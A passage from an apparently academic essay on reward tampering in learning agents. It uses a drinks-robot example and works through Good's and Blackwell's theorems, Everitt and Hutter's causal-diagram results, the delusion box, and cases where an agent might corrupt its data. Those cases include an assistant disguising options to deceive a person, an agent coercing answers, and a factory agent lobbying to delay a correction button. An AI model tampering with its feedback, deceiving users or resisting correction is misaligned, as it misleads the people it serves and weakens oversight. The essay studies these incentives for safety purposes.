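A different failure occurs if the agent's only distribution contains no information about tampering. The robot then believes that overwriting the message changes nothing, so it considers both messages equally likely whether or not it tampers. It has no direct incentive to tamper, as Theorem 27 implies. But if it overwrites the message by accident, it will read "coffee" and become 90% confident for no good reason. Theorem 27 concerns the agent's expectations, which can be consistent even when a wrong likelihood leads the agent to mistaken beliefs.

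### Can anyone bias an inquiry on purpose?

Philosophers have debated the same question about people. Suppose someone wants to believe that their colleagues like them, whether or not it's true. Could they investigate in a way that they expect to produce favourable evidence? Derek Parfit thought something like this was possible. He suggested that a person who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

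Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that people cannot bias an inquiry towards a claim, at least if they know what they are doing. He counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if the expected support for the claim afterwards is higher than its support now. He argues that knowing how someone selected the evidence changes what the evidence shows. A juror who hears only the prosecution expects damaging facts, so facts no worse than expected give the juror no new reason to think the defendant guilty. Similarly, a creationist book whose arguments are weaker than the reader expected should make the reader more confident in evolution.

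Withholding bad news fails too. Salow imagines asking a loyal, well-informed friend to speak up if one is popular and to say nothing otherwise. The friend's silence would then be bad news. The drinks robot would face the same problem if it blocked every "tea" message, because a blank screen would raise its belief in tea to 0.9, just as the message would have.

Salow points out that a stopping rule can guarantee more heads than tails without guaranteeing evidence that a coin is biased towards heads. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and an investigator tosses it until heads are ahead. After n tails and n + 1 heads, the evidence favours bias over fairness by a factor of 1.2 × 0.96ⁿ. This factor is 1.2 if the first toss is heads, but it falls below 1 once there have been five tails. With 49 tails and 50 heads it is about 0.16, so the evidence favours fairness by roughly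 six to one.

Salow sets aside several strategies that do work, and they correspond closely to the assumptions behind Theorem 27. Someone could print the case for a claim in a clean, bold font and the case against it in Comic Sans, which exploits a known error in how they respond to evidence. They could influence the claim itself, as when someone wondering whether they will get lung cancer decides to smoke. They could also ask a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, and count on forgetting the request, so that they would later read the evidence without knowing what produced it.

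Salow also grants that someone who cares only about being 90% sure can improve their chances by investigating until they reach 90% and then stopping. This doesn't count as bias on his definition, since their average final confidence still equals their starting confidence. If they start at 50%, the strategy can succeed at most 0.5/0.9 of the time, or about 56%, because a higher success rate would put the average above 50%.

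### When an agent cannot tell what evidence it has

Salow's argument depends on what he calls the *access principle*: for any proposition, a person's evidence entails whether that proposition is part of the evidence. He argues that biased inquiry is impossible if and only if this principle holds.

Many philosophers reject the principle because of cases like this one. A person who looks at a red wall in good light gains the evidence that it is red. If the wall were white under a red lamp, they would not gain that evidence, because it would be false. But they couldn't tell that they lacked it, since the wall would look the same.

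Salow shows how one could exploit this asymmetry. The person asks a friend to paint a white wall red if the person is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. Suppose the person starts out 50% confident of being popular. If they are popular, they see a red wall and become certain. If they are not, they learn nothing and stay at 50%. The expected confidence is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

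Conservation of expected evidence has failed. It requires the agent to weight each piece of evidence by the probability of receiving it. In the bad case, the person learns only that the wall is either red or white, which was certain from the start, so updating on it changes nothing. But they receive evidence this weak only when the wall is white, which has a probability of 0.5. If they could tell that this was all they had received, they would conclude that the wall was white. Their confidence that it was red would drop to 0, and the average would again be 0.5.

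Salow thinks it absurd that this scheme could reassure anyone, and concludes that the common view of the red wall is wrong. A defender of that view might reply that asking the friend to set up the trick spoils the evidence, but that an ordinary look can still show that the wall is red. Salow answers that even the ordinary look would then be an investigation that can't go badly, since it could confirm that the wall is the colour it appears to be but never count against it. He admits that he can't say how to reject the common view without accepting scepticism about the external world.

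Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, takes the opposite side. He maintains that evidence can include facts about the external world and accepts that this makes biased inquiry possible. His definition of bias is stricter, requiring confidence to rise whatever the result. The popularity scheme doesn't meet it, because an unpopular person's confidence stays at 50%. For Theorem 27, what matters is the weaker sense of bias, in which confidence rises on average, because the agent values plans by their expected score.

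Das's main example does meet the stricter definition. A person is about to look at a wall and smell it, and is 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is sandalwood but white, under a red lamp, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood, with sandalwood perfume on it. The person knows that both tricks can't happen together. If there is no trick, they learn both facts and become certain. In the lamp case, they still learn by smell that the wall is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood and raises their confidence that it is red sandalwood to 0.99/0.995, about 99.5%. The perfume case works the same way with colour. So their confidence rises in all three cases, and they know beforehand that it will.

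The recipe needs several sources that can mislead the agent without its noticing, and the agent must know that no two will do so at once. If the person also thought the wall might be both white and made of ordinary wood, they would learn nothing in that case and their confidence would not change.

Kevin Dorst has argued that evidence can't have this structure. On his view, any two bodies of evidence a person might receive are either incompatible or one includes the other, and the sandalwood case breaks this rule. Das replies that people regularly rely on one sense while another is failing, so looking and smelling should each be able to supply evidence on their own. One could instead hold that evidence covers only a person's own experiences. Das objects that people can misjudge even those. Someone who expects scalding water from a tap may take icy water for hot during the first few seconds.

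The dispute does not apply to the agents in the 2018 report. Everitt and Hutter define an agent's evidence as the sequence of inputs it has received, where each input comes from a finite set. Two different sequences are never compatible, and the agent always knows which one it has. Das calls evidence with this structure *partitional*, and he agrees that the kind of bias he describes cannot arise with it.

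A built system might not have evidence of this kind. Engineers often put a recogniser between a sensor and the rest of a program, which then treats the recogniser's output as fact. Suppose the drinks robot records "the person asked for coffee" whenever the word "coffee" appears on its screen, and updates on that record as if it were certain. After overwriting the message, the robot has false evidence and no way to notice. If the person's requests match their wishes 90% of the time, the robot's belief that the person wants coffee rises to 0.9, and so does the value of tampering. The robot has one distribution and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a claim about the person instead of to the word on the screen. Its designers could prevent this by having it update on the word itself and infer the person's request from that.

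## Why uncorrupted data are usually more useful to the agent

Theorem 27 compares policies that produce the same actions. For example, a robot that always serves coffee expects a value of 0.5 whether or not it overwrites the message. A sensible robot would instead read the message before choosing which drink to serve.

If it leaves the channel alone, it serves whichever drink the message names and is right 90% of the time. If it overwrites the message, it learns nothing, so the best it can do is serve coffee. An integrated Bayesian robot therefore calculates

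V(π_clean) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.72,

V(π_corrupt) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The robot prefers the clean message by 0.22. It would accept any loss smaller than 0.22 to keep the message clean, for example by taking a longer route to the kitchen to avoid damaging the message cable. It would also refuse to tamper with the message for any benefit smaller than 0.22.

| Value to the integrated robot | Message untouched | Message overwritten |
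|---|---|---|
| Robot serves the drink named in the message | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Robot serves coffee whatever the message | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot with a separate reward predictor assigns 0.9 to both entries in the right-hand column, which makes tampering worthwhile. The integrated robot has no separate predictor for tampering to distort, so tampering only deprives it of information.

The 0.22 is an average over what the person might want. If the person wants coffee, the clean policy is worth 0.9 and tampering is worth 1, so the robot would do better to tamper. If the person wants tea, the clean policy is worth 0.54 and tampering is worth 0. The robot doesn't know which the person wants, and tampering loses more in the second case than it gains in the first.

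### Good's theorem

The drinks robot is an instance of a general result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on probabilities that take more evidence into account. Ayer's example was a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins, given only that the champion jockey is riding, is correct relative to that evidence, just as the probability given everything the bettor knows is correct relative to the larger body of evidence.

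Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof, which needs only a few lines. Let u(a, R) be the utility of act a if R is the true hypothesis. For each act a and each possible piece of data d, define

f(a, d) = Σ P(R) · P(d | R) · u(a, R),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. This is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the data turn out to be d.

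1. An agent that chooses before seeing the data must pick one act for all cases. Its best expected utility is the largest value, over acts, of Σ f(a, d), where the sum runs over the data.
2. An agent that chooses after seeing the data can pick a different act for each d. By Bayes' rule, the act with the highest expected utility after d is also the act with the largest f(a, d). The agent's expected utility is therefore the sum, over the data, of the largest f(a, d) for each d.
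3. Let a₀ be the act that the agent would have chosen in step 1. It is still available after every d, and the best act after d is at least as good as a₀. Adding up over the data, the total in step 2 is at least as large as the total in step 1.

For an honest message, the values of f in the drinks example are as follows.

| | Message reads "coffee" | Message reads "tea" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
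| Serve coffee | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Serve tea | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

If the robot chooses before seeing the message, it has to pick one row, and the better row is worth 0.5. If it chooses afterwards, it can take the larger number in each column, which gives 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72. If it overwrites the message, the "tea" column contains only zeros, so choosing afterwards is worth no more than picking a row beforehand.

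The two totals are equal only when a single act is best after every possible result. This can happen even if the data change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the message were correct only 60% of the time. After reading "tea", the robot would be 60% confident that the person wanted tea, but a cup of tea would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and a cup of coffee 0.4. The robot would serve coffee regardless, so it would have no reason to protect the message. The message is useful to the robot only if it is correct more than 62.5% of the time.

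Similarly, if the robot started out more than about 84% sure that the person wanted coffee, even a message with 90% accuracy could not get it to serve tea. An agent can therefore lose its preference for clean data when it is already so confident that the data could not change its choice.

Good's theorem also assumes that the observation is free, that making it does not change how well the available acts turn out, and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the theorem's conclusion is false when such conditions fail.

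### Earlier versions of the argument

Good was not the first to prove the result. Frank Ramsey had proved something very similar in a two-page note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and L. J. Savage published an independent proof in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, who published two closely related arguments in 1931.

Both of Hosiasson's arguments concern a series of bets. In one, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match the frequencies of the events, and showed that a better-informed bettor would actually win at least as much. In the other, she dropped that assumption and showed only that the bettor's *expected* winnings, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, would be at least as high. The drinks robot's preference for a clean message is of this weaker kind, because it depends on the robot believing that the message is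 usually right. If the message were usually wrong, the robot would still give something up to protect it, and would serve worse drinks.

Good noted that his result might seem to justify only gathering *new* evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about using the evidence one already has. He answered that existing evidence can be treated as a record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore applies if looking something up takes practically no effort. This extends the result to the stored data of an agent that learns from people. For example, a robot that expects to consult its log of past complaints has the same reason not to delete an entry as it has not to block a new complaint.

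### Information that pays off later

Good's agent acts once, but most agents that learn a reward will act many times on what they learn. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the value of information for this longer case. They describe the agent's situation by its physical state s, together with the history h of everything it has observed. If h₀ is the empty history with which the agent began, the value of its information is

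V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀),

where V* is the expected return of an agent that acts optimally from then on. Comparing the same physical state with and without the history separates what the agent has learned from what it has gained by moving to a better place.

Watching television for an hour may add many new observations to the agent's history, but it has no value if none of them can help the agent earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value because it leaves the agent with less of the maze to search.

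Lidayan and colleagues also give an example in which getting information takes energy. A caterpillar hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but 10% of the time a nearby bush is better. The caterpillar can eat where it is, or spend energy on a trip to the bush. It can then stay at the bush if the food there is better, or return to the weed for good if it isn't. Only a sufficiently patient caterpillar makes the trip, because it uses the energy immediately and any benefit comes later.

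Patience also makes uncorrupted reward data more valuable. Suppose the drinks robot gets one message and then serves the same person a drink every day, without ever finding out whether the person liked it. The person's wish doesn't change, so an honest message adds 0.22 to the value of every drink. If the first drink counts in full, the message is worth 0.22 / (1 − γ) in total, which is 0.44 when γ = 0.5 and 2.2 when γ = 0.9. Designers might make an agent more short-sighted so that it won't take a long time to corrupt a separate reward predictor, but the same change would weaken an integrated agent's reason to keep its data clean.

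### When corruption only adds noise

Good compared having data with having none, but corrupted data often still contain some information. We therefore also need to know whether a corrupted signal can be more useful than the clean one. David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that it cannot if the corruption only adds noise.

Suppose one can produce the corrupted data d′ by taking the clean data d and altering them at random, using a procedure that has no access to the truth beyond what is in d. If G(d′ | d) is the probability that the procedure turns d into d′, then

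P(d′ | R) = Σ G(d′ | d) · P(d | R),

where the sum runs over the possible clean data. Statisticians call the corrupted signal a *garbling* of the clean one. What matters is that R does not appear in G. Overwriting the message is a garbling in which G("coffee" | d) = 1 for every d. Replacing half of all "tea" messages with "coffee" is a milder one.

Blackwell's theorem is that one signal is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever their prior and utilities, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Sherman and Stein had already proved this for signals with finitely many values. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

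One half of the theorem is easy to see. An agent with the clean signal can always add the noise itself. The drinks robot could read an honest message and, whenever it reads "tea", toss a coin to decide whether to treat it as "coffee". It would then serve exactly the drinks that it would have served if someone had tampered with half of the "tea" messages. This strategy is worth

0.475 × 1 + 0.225 × 0.6 = 0.61,

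where 0.475 is the probability that a coffee drinker gets coffee and 0.225 the probability that a tea drinker gets tea. Since the robot can also ignore the coin and earn 0.72, it can't do worse with the clean message. The other half of the theorem, that any signal which is not a garbling will suit some decision-maker better, is much harder to prove.

A designer seldom knows what the agent currently believes about R*, so it helps that the result holds for every decision-maker. If a form of tampering only adds noise, an integrated agent has nothing to gain from its effect on the data, whichever candidates for R* the agent favours.

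But a garbled message can be worth as much as the original. Suppose the robot could rewire the channel so that every "coffee" message reads "tea" and every "tea" message reads "coffee". This is a garbling too, but the robot knows about the switch and can reverse it, so the message is still worth 0.72. The robot is therefore indifferent to this form of corruption, although a reader who didn't know about the switch would be misled.

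Blackwell's ordering also leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, the original channel is correct 90% of the time for both coffee and tea drinkers, while a second channel might always be correct for coffee drinkers but correct 70% of the time for tea drinkers. Neither is a garbling of the other, so the robot's preference depends on the rewards. With the drinks robot's rewards, the original is slightly better, at 0.72 against 0.71. If a satisfied tea drinker were worth 0.3 instead of 0.6, the second channel would be better, at 0.605 against 0.585.

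Blackwell showed that with only two hypotheses, as here, all his ways of comparing signals agree and the two kinds of error describe the signals fully, so one can check this from the error rates alone. A robot that must never misjudge a coffee drinker would have to ignore the original channel and would misjudge every tea drinker, whereas with the second channel it would misjudge only 30% of them. A robot that can tolerate a 10% error rate for coffee drinkers does better with the original channel, which gives it a 10% error rate for tea drinkers, compared with 27% for the second channel. Tampering that removes one kind of error while adding another therefore does more than add noise, and Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule out that an agent would want it.

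### Everitt and Hutter's conclusion

Everitt and Hutter draw the same distinction between clean and informative data in a remark after the proof of Theorem 27. If one policy corrupts the data and another doesn't, the agent will probably know more about R* under the clean policy. It can then fit its actions more closely to R*, so the integrated agent will generally prefer policies with more informative data. They add that policies that don't corrupt the data will generate more informative data "often, but not necessary always".

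Good's theorem supports the preference for informative data. Whether uncorrupted data are more informative is an empirical question that depends on how the particular channel works. Blackwell's theorem shows that they are at least as informative in one large class of cases, in which tampering only scrambles what the person sent. Everitt and Hutter give no theorem for the remaining cases, and they hedge their claim accordingly.

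The report also does not estimate how strong the preference would be. In the drinks example it is 0.22 out of a possible 0.8, but that number depends on the message's accuracy and the rewards in the table. With a less accurate message or a more confident robot, the preference could be zero.

### The same conclusion from a causal diagram

In the 2021 revision of their later paper, Everitt and Hutter, with Kumar and Krakovna, conclude that the agent prefers informative data by asking which *instrumental goals* it could have, rather than by calculating values. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward.

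A causal influence diagram represents the agent's situation. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show possible causal influences, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

For an agent that tries to learn R*, the diagram contains R* and, at each step, the state of the world and the data the person provides. R* influences the data, and the agent's actions influence later states and later data. Each reward depends on R* and the current state. The agent sees the data before choosing its next action, so a path runs from an early action through the data to a later action, then through the state of the world to a reward.

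The authors then make three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram.

- *The data are private to the agent.* There is no arrow from the data to the state of the world. This would fail if the kitchen staff also read the message and started making whichever drink it named. The robot might then overwrite the message to get a pot of coffee ready, and not because of anything it could learn.
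- *The data are uninformative about how states change.* There is no arrow from R* to the state of the world. Suppose people who want tea also tend to lock the kitchen. The message would then be evidence about the door, and the robot might prefer a channel that helped it predict the lock over one that helped it choose the drink.
- *The rewards do not depend on the data.* There is no arrow from the data to a reward. A person who simply enjoyed seeing the word "coffee" on a screen would create such an arrow, and so would a separate reward predictor.

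Under the privacy assumption and the assumption about rewards, the data can affect rewards only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is therefore to make them more informative. Because the data are uninformative about how states change, this gives the paper's Claim 4, that under the three assumptions the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function, R*.

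Claim 4 is broader than Theorem 27 in that it doesn't require two policies with matching actions. But a diagram can't show that the agent would gain from better data, or how much. Good's theorem shows that the gain is positive whenever the data could change what the agent does.

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors say that the assumptions will often not hold completely, and regard them mainly as a way to identify what could go wrong in a particular system. They give the example of a related assumption about reward functions, which may fail if others can see an agent's reward function. The agent may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent whose ratings are public could have a similar reason to improve them.

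They also warn that wanting more information can itself be harmful, for example if an agent forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The drinks robot would give up to 0.08 to replace its message with one that was always correct, since a perfect message is worth 0.8. If it could get a perfect answer by waking the person at three in the morning, it would, unless it expected R* to penalise this by more than 0.08. Claim 4 rules out the agent wanting to make its data less informative, but it does not limit how the agent makes them more informative.

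### Rocks and diamonds

The grid world with rocks and diamonds illustrates this goal. As before, the initial settings wrongly reward rocks. The agent can flip each setting by standing on its tile, and visiting the user restores the intended settings.

Everitt and Hutter compare several optimal agents in this world. An agent that scores futures with its current reward function and plans for possible changes to it gathers rocks, avoiding both the user and the tiles. An agent that uses its current reward function but ignores possible changes doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds, as the user intended. An agent that tries to learn R* and trusts the user's correction also gathers diamonds, but it visits the user on purpose.

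A simplified version shows why the detour is worthwhile. Suppose the agent will deliver one item, worth 1 if the user wants it and −1 if not. The initial settings have made the agent 80% confident that the user wants rocks. If it delivers a rock without asking, its expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it visits the user first, it will deliver the right item and earn 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of four steps reduces that 1 to about 0.66, so the agent still asks, but a delay of five steps reduces it to about 0.59, so the agent delivers a rock without asking.

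This agent gains nothing by flipping a tile, because it would know that it had changed the setting itself and that the new setting was not evidence of what the user wants. It would also lose nothing by flipping a tile after visiting the user, since it would remember the correction. It therefore prefers to keep data uncorrupted only if it still expects to use them.

The agent can't learn within the model how the data relate to R*, because it never observes R* or the rewards that follow from it. The designer therefore has to supply the likelihood.

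### An agent that seeks only knowledge

Researchers had already described an agent that protects its observations for a different reason. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. As part of each action, the agent supplies a small program that turns what the environment sends into what the agent sees.

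Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent: one that maximises reward, one that pursues a goal, one that tries to predict its observations, and one that seeks knowledge. The reward-maximiser uses the box because it can then show itself the maximum reward at every step. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard restates their argument for an agent that isn't sure whether the box exists. If p is the probability that it does, and r is the average reward the agent would get without using it, then using the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If the agent would average 0.5 without the box, this threshold is two-thirds.

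The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, because the observations it programs itself are the easiest to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite objective. Its utility for a history is minus the probability it assigned to that history, so it does best when it gets observations it could not have foreseen. In the drinks example, an honest message gives it a utility of −0.5, and an overwritten message, which it can predict with certainty, gives it −1. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this one of their four agents behaves completely as expected.

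Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the argument applies if the box cannot generate random observations and the agent cannot predict the environment. If the box could produce pure noise, its observations would be as unpredictable as possible, but the agent would learn nothing from them. Lidayan and colleagues describe a practical form of this problem, in which an agent that receives extra reward for surprising observations gets stuck watching a television that changes channels at random.

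*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two versions of the knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent maximises how unpredictable its observations are, and an information-seeking agent maximises how much it expects them to change its beliefs. In a deterministic world these goals are equivalent, because observations are unpredictable only when the agent is ignorant of something about the world. The goals differ when there is noise, as four possible messages to the drinks robot show.

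| Message | Unpredictability (bits) | Expected information about the person's wish (bits) | Value to the integrated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Honest, correct 60% of the time | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Replaced by the result of a coin toss | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always "coffee" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An entropy-seeking agent would value a coin toss as much as an honest message. An information-seeking agent would protect both honest messages, including the one that is correct only 60% of the time. The integrated robot would protect only the message that is correct 90% of the time, because the other message can't change which drink the robot serves.

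The information-seeking agent thus protects its data most reliably, but its goal doesn't include the task the data are meant to support. An information-seeking robot, for example, would read the person's message carefully but have no reason to bring a drink. Hibbard made a similar objection to the original knowledge-seeking agent, arguing that its utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different goals.

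## When an agent with accurate beliefs still corrupts its data

The integrated robot would give up as much as 0.22 to keep an honest message, but that preference can disappear or reverse even if the robot makes no mistakes. Suppose from here on that its prior and likelihood are correct, so it knows how many people want tea, how accurate each message is and what its own tampering would do. Four changes to the drinks example show how the preference can still disappear or reverse.

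| Change to the example | Value of leaving the message alone | Value of interfering | Robot's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot starts out 95% sure of coffee and can overwrite the message | 0.95 | 0.95 | None |
| The robot can swap the two labels | 0.72 | 0.72 | None |
| The robot can press the person for an answer that is 99% accurate | 0.72 | 0.792 | Press the person |
| The robot can take a shortcut worth 0.3 that destroys the message | 0.72 | 0.8 | Take the shortcut |

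A robot that is initially 95% sure a person wants coffee is still 68% sure after reading "tea", so it serves coffee anyway. Because the reading doesn't change what it serves, the robot has no reason to preserve the channel through which the one person in twenty who wants tea could ask for it.

This indifference can disappear if another message is on its way. Suppose the person sends two messages, each independently correct 90% of the time. The robot will serve tea if both read "tea", which raises its expected reward from 0.95 to about 0.965. If it overwrites either message, its expected reward falls back to 0.95, because one message alone adds nothing. The robot therefore has a reason to protect each message if it expects to have the other.

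Swapping the labels leaves the robot no worse off only if it is certain the swap worked. If it were only 90% sure, its decoded message would be right 82% of the time and worth 0.656, so it would again prefer the clean message.

In a chess example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can invert its goal from winning to losing without changing the colour it will play. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This inversion changes what counts as success, whereas the drinks robot's swap changes only the evidence about what the person wants.

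The robot gains 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.072 by pressing the person. Such pressure is a small version of the forceful interrogation that worries Everitt and Hutter. They add that an agent prevented from influencing which reward function it infers can still speed up its learning, possibly by undesirable means.

The shortcut creates an indirect incentive to corrupt data. The robot gets 0.5 for serving coffee without a message and 0.3 for the shortcut, and it would accept any shortcut worth more than 0.22. The person is better off by 0.08 on average, but coffee drinkers gain (1.3 instead of 0.9) and tea drinkers lose (0.3 instead of 0.54). A designer might still object, for instance because the message channel is also needed to correct the robot later. In that case, the calculation should include that later use, which would raise the threshold above 0.22.

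### Faking a choice to learn a preference

An agent can also get better data by deceiving the person who supplies it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that shares a person's reward function but has to learn what it is. Both the assistant and the person may see only part of the situation.

In one example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal about whether a computer is optimised for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU comes from AMD or Intel. Both computers are CPU-optimised, so her choice would show only whether she prefers AMD or Intel. If the assistant makes one of them look GPU-optimised, her choice instead shows whether she prefers GPU-optimised or CPU-optimised computers. The assistant needs to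 know this because it will later have to choose between the two types for her.

Suppose the right type of computer is worth 1 to her and the right brand of CPU is worth 0.1. If the assistant shows her the real options, she gets the right brand, but the assistant later has to guess the type and is right half the time, for an expected total of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Faking the choice corrupts what she observes but makes her choice more informative about R*. She then gets the right brand only half the time, and the assistant later picks the right type, for an expected total of 0.05 + 1 = 1.05.

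She could avoid this by using her choice of brand as a code, for example by picking AMD whenever she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since she and the assistant would first have to agree on a code that overrides her immediate preference. They prove that in some such situations, every optimal pair of strategies requires either the assistant to interfere or the person to sometimes act against her immediate preference. This holds even if the assistant can send her messages.

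If the person can also send messages to the assistant, and communicating takes no time or effort, there is always an optimal pair of strategies without interference. With the numbers above, asking her directly is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. But Emmons and colleagues point out that real communication takes time and effort, and asking about every decision would be cumbersome. If a question lowers her payoff by more than 0.05, the assistant does better by faking the choice.

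An assistant may also hide information from a person who makes mistakes. In another example, the person must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she errs more often when the options seem closer in value. In their calculation, she picks the better setting about 87% of the time with the manual and 98% with the summary. Anyone trying to learn from her choices which setting is better would therefore get more accurate data by withholding the manual.

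In research on self-driving cars, a car may interfere with other drivers to learn about them. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an "exploratory action" that a car can take before changing lanes, such as turning on its indicator or nudging into the lane, to see how the other driver responds. Both actions can reveal whether the driver will give way, but nudging into the lane imposes much more on them.

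*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that, in simulations, a car that probed human drivers did better overall than one that learned passively. People's behaviour was fixed in the model, so the simulations could not show whether drivers would start to distrust a car that kept testing them.

### When messages do more than inform

Under the three assumptions of Claim 4, the only reason an agent can have to influence its data is to make them more informative about R*. If an assumption fails, the agent may have another reason. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) likewise distinguishes between changing something to get information and changing it to control the outcome directly.

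The first assumption, that the data are private to the agent, fails if the kitchen staff make a pot of coffee for the whole office whenever the message reads "coffee". If the pot is worth 0.5, leaving the message alone is worth 0.72 + 0.25 = 0.97, because the staff make the pot half the time. Overwriting the message is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The robot therefore overwrites the message, as it would for any pot worth more than 0.44. If it could ask the staff for coffee, it would leave the message alone.

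The second assumption is that the data reveal nothing about how the world works. Suppose only one of two kettles works, each is equally likely to be that one, and the person gets no drink if the robot picks the broken one. The robot can change the question on the screen so that the person's reply identifies the working kettle instead of the drink they want. With the original question, the robot usually knows which drink to make but has to guess the kettle, so the reply is worth 0.72 / 2 = 0.36. With the new question, it always picks the right kettle and serves coffee, which is worth 0.5. The robot therefore changes the question, which makes its data *less* informative about R*. It would keep the original question only if it could already guess the right kettle more than about 69% of the time.

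The third assumption is that rewards do not depend on the data themselves. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a car factory that violates this assumption. The agent running the factory earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people decide that petrol cars are a bad idea and press a button, which changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. At each step, the agent can either build ten cars or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later button press.

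Delaying the press by one step gains the agent 10 before discounting, because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10. The agent gives up only 2 to lobby for one step. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied for a delay whenever lobbying had any effect.

Holtman's agent does not treat the button press as evidence about R*. If petrol cars were a bad idea from the start, an integrated agent that foresaw the press would already know what it meant and build electric cars immediately. But Holtman also suggests thinking of the press as a new law that makes petrol cars less profitable. If R* is the factory's profit, the law changes the reward, and even an agent with accurate beliefs about R* would have a reason to lobby.

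### Data can be accurate without being freely given

An agent's data can be informative, uncorrupted, or obtained in a way the person would accept. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Source of the data | How informative | Uncorrupted? | Obtained as the person would wish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message that the robot leaves alone | 90% accurate | Yes | Yes |
| A message that the person types carelessly | 60% accurate | Yes | Yes |
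| The person's diary, which the robot reads in secret | 99% accurate | Yes | No |
| A message whose labels the robot has swapped | 90% accurate once decoded | No | No |
| A choice between two computers, one of which the assistant has disguised | Reveals the strong preference | No | Only if the person agreed to such tests |

An integrated agent values its data only for how useful the information is, unless R* might also penalise the way the agent gets it. The robot would rather read the diary than wait for a message, and would rather have a message with swapped labels than one the person typed carelessly.

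Pressing the person is harder to classify. It changes the person who supplies the data, which can be a form of corruption, but in the example their answer reports their wish more accurately than the voluntary message would. The example assumes that the answer is 99% accurate. People under pressure may say whatever will end it, and a robot with a correct likelihood would take this into account. If pressure lowered the accuracy of the answer below 90%, the robot would prefer to wait for the voluntary message.

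Whether an action removes information can depend on what the recipient knows about the agent's policy. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work on her computer and hides the others. If she knows only that it hid some entries, she learns less from the shorter list than she would from the full one. But if she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the shorter list which ones will work.

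### Counting interference as a cost

Designers could give the agent a prior under which R* probably penalises coercion and tampering. The integrated agent aims at R* itself, so it would gain nothing by deleting the penalty from its own code.

Even a tiny expected penalty would stop the robot from overwriting a message it doesn't need or swapping the labels, since it gains nothing from either. The expected penalty would have to exceed 0.072 to deter it from pressing the person, and 0.08 to deter it from taking the shortcut. If the robot thought there was a 10% chance that being pressed was as bad for the person as not getting a cup of coffee they wanted, the expected penalty would be 0.1, and it would wait for the message.

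The penalty also has to distinguish coercion from ordinary questions. Suppose the robot gets no message unless it asks for one, and its prior penalises polite questions and pressure equally. It would never ask politely, because pressure gives a better answer for the same penalty. It would pressure the person if the penalty were below 0.292, and serve coffee without asking if it were higher. More generally, Everitt and Hutter think it is probably hard to design a reward function that punishes every kind of corruption.

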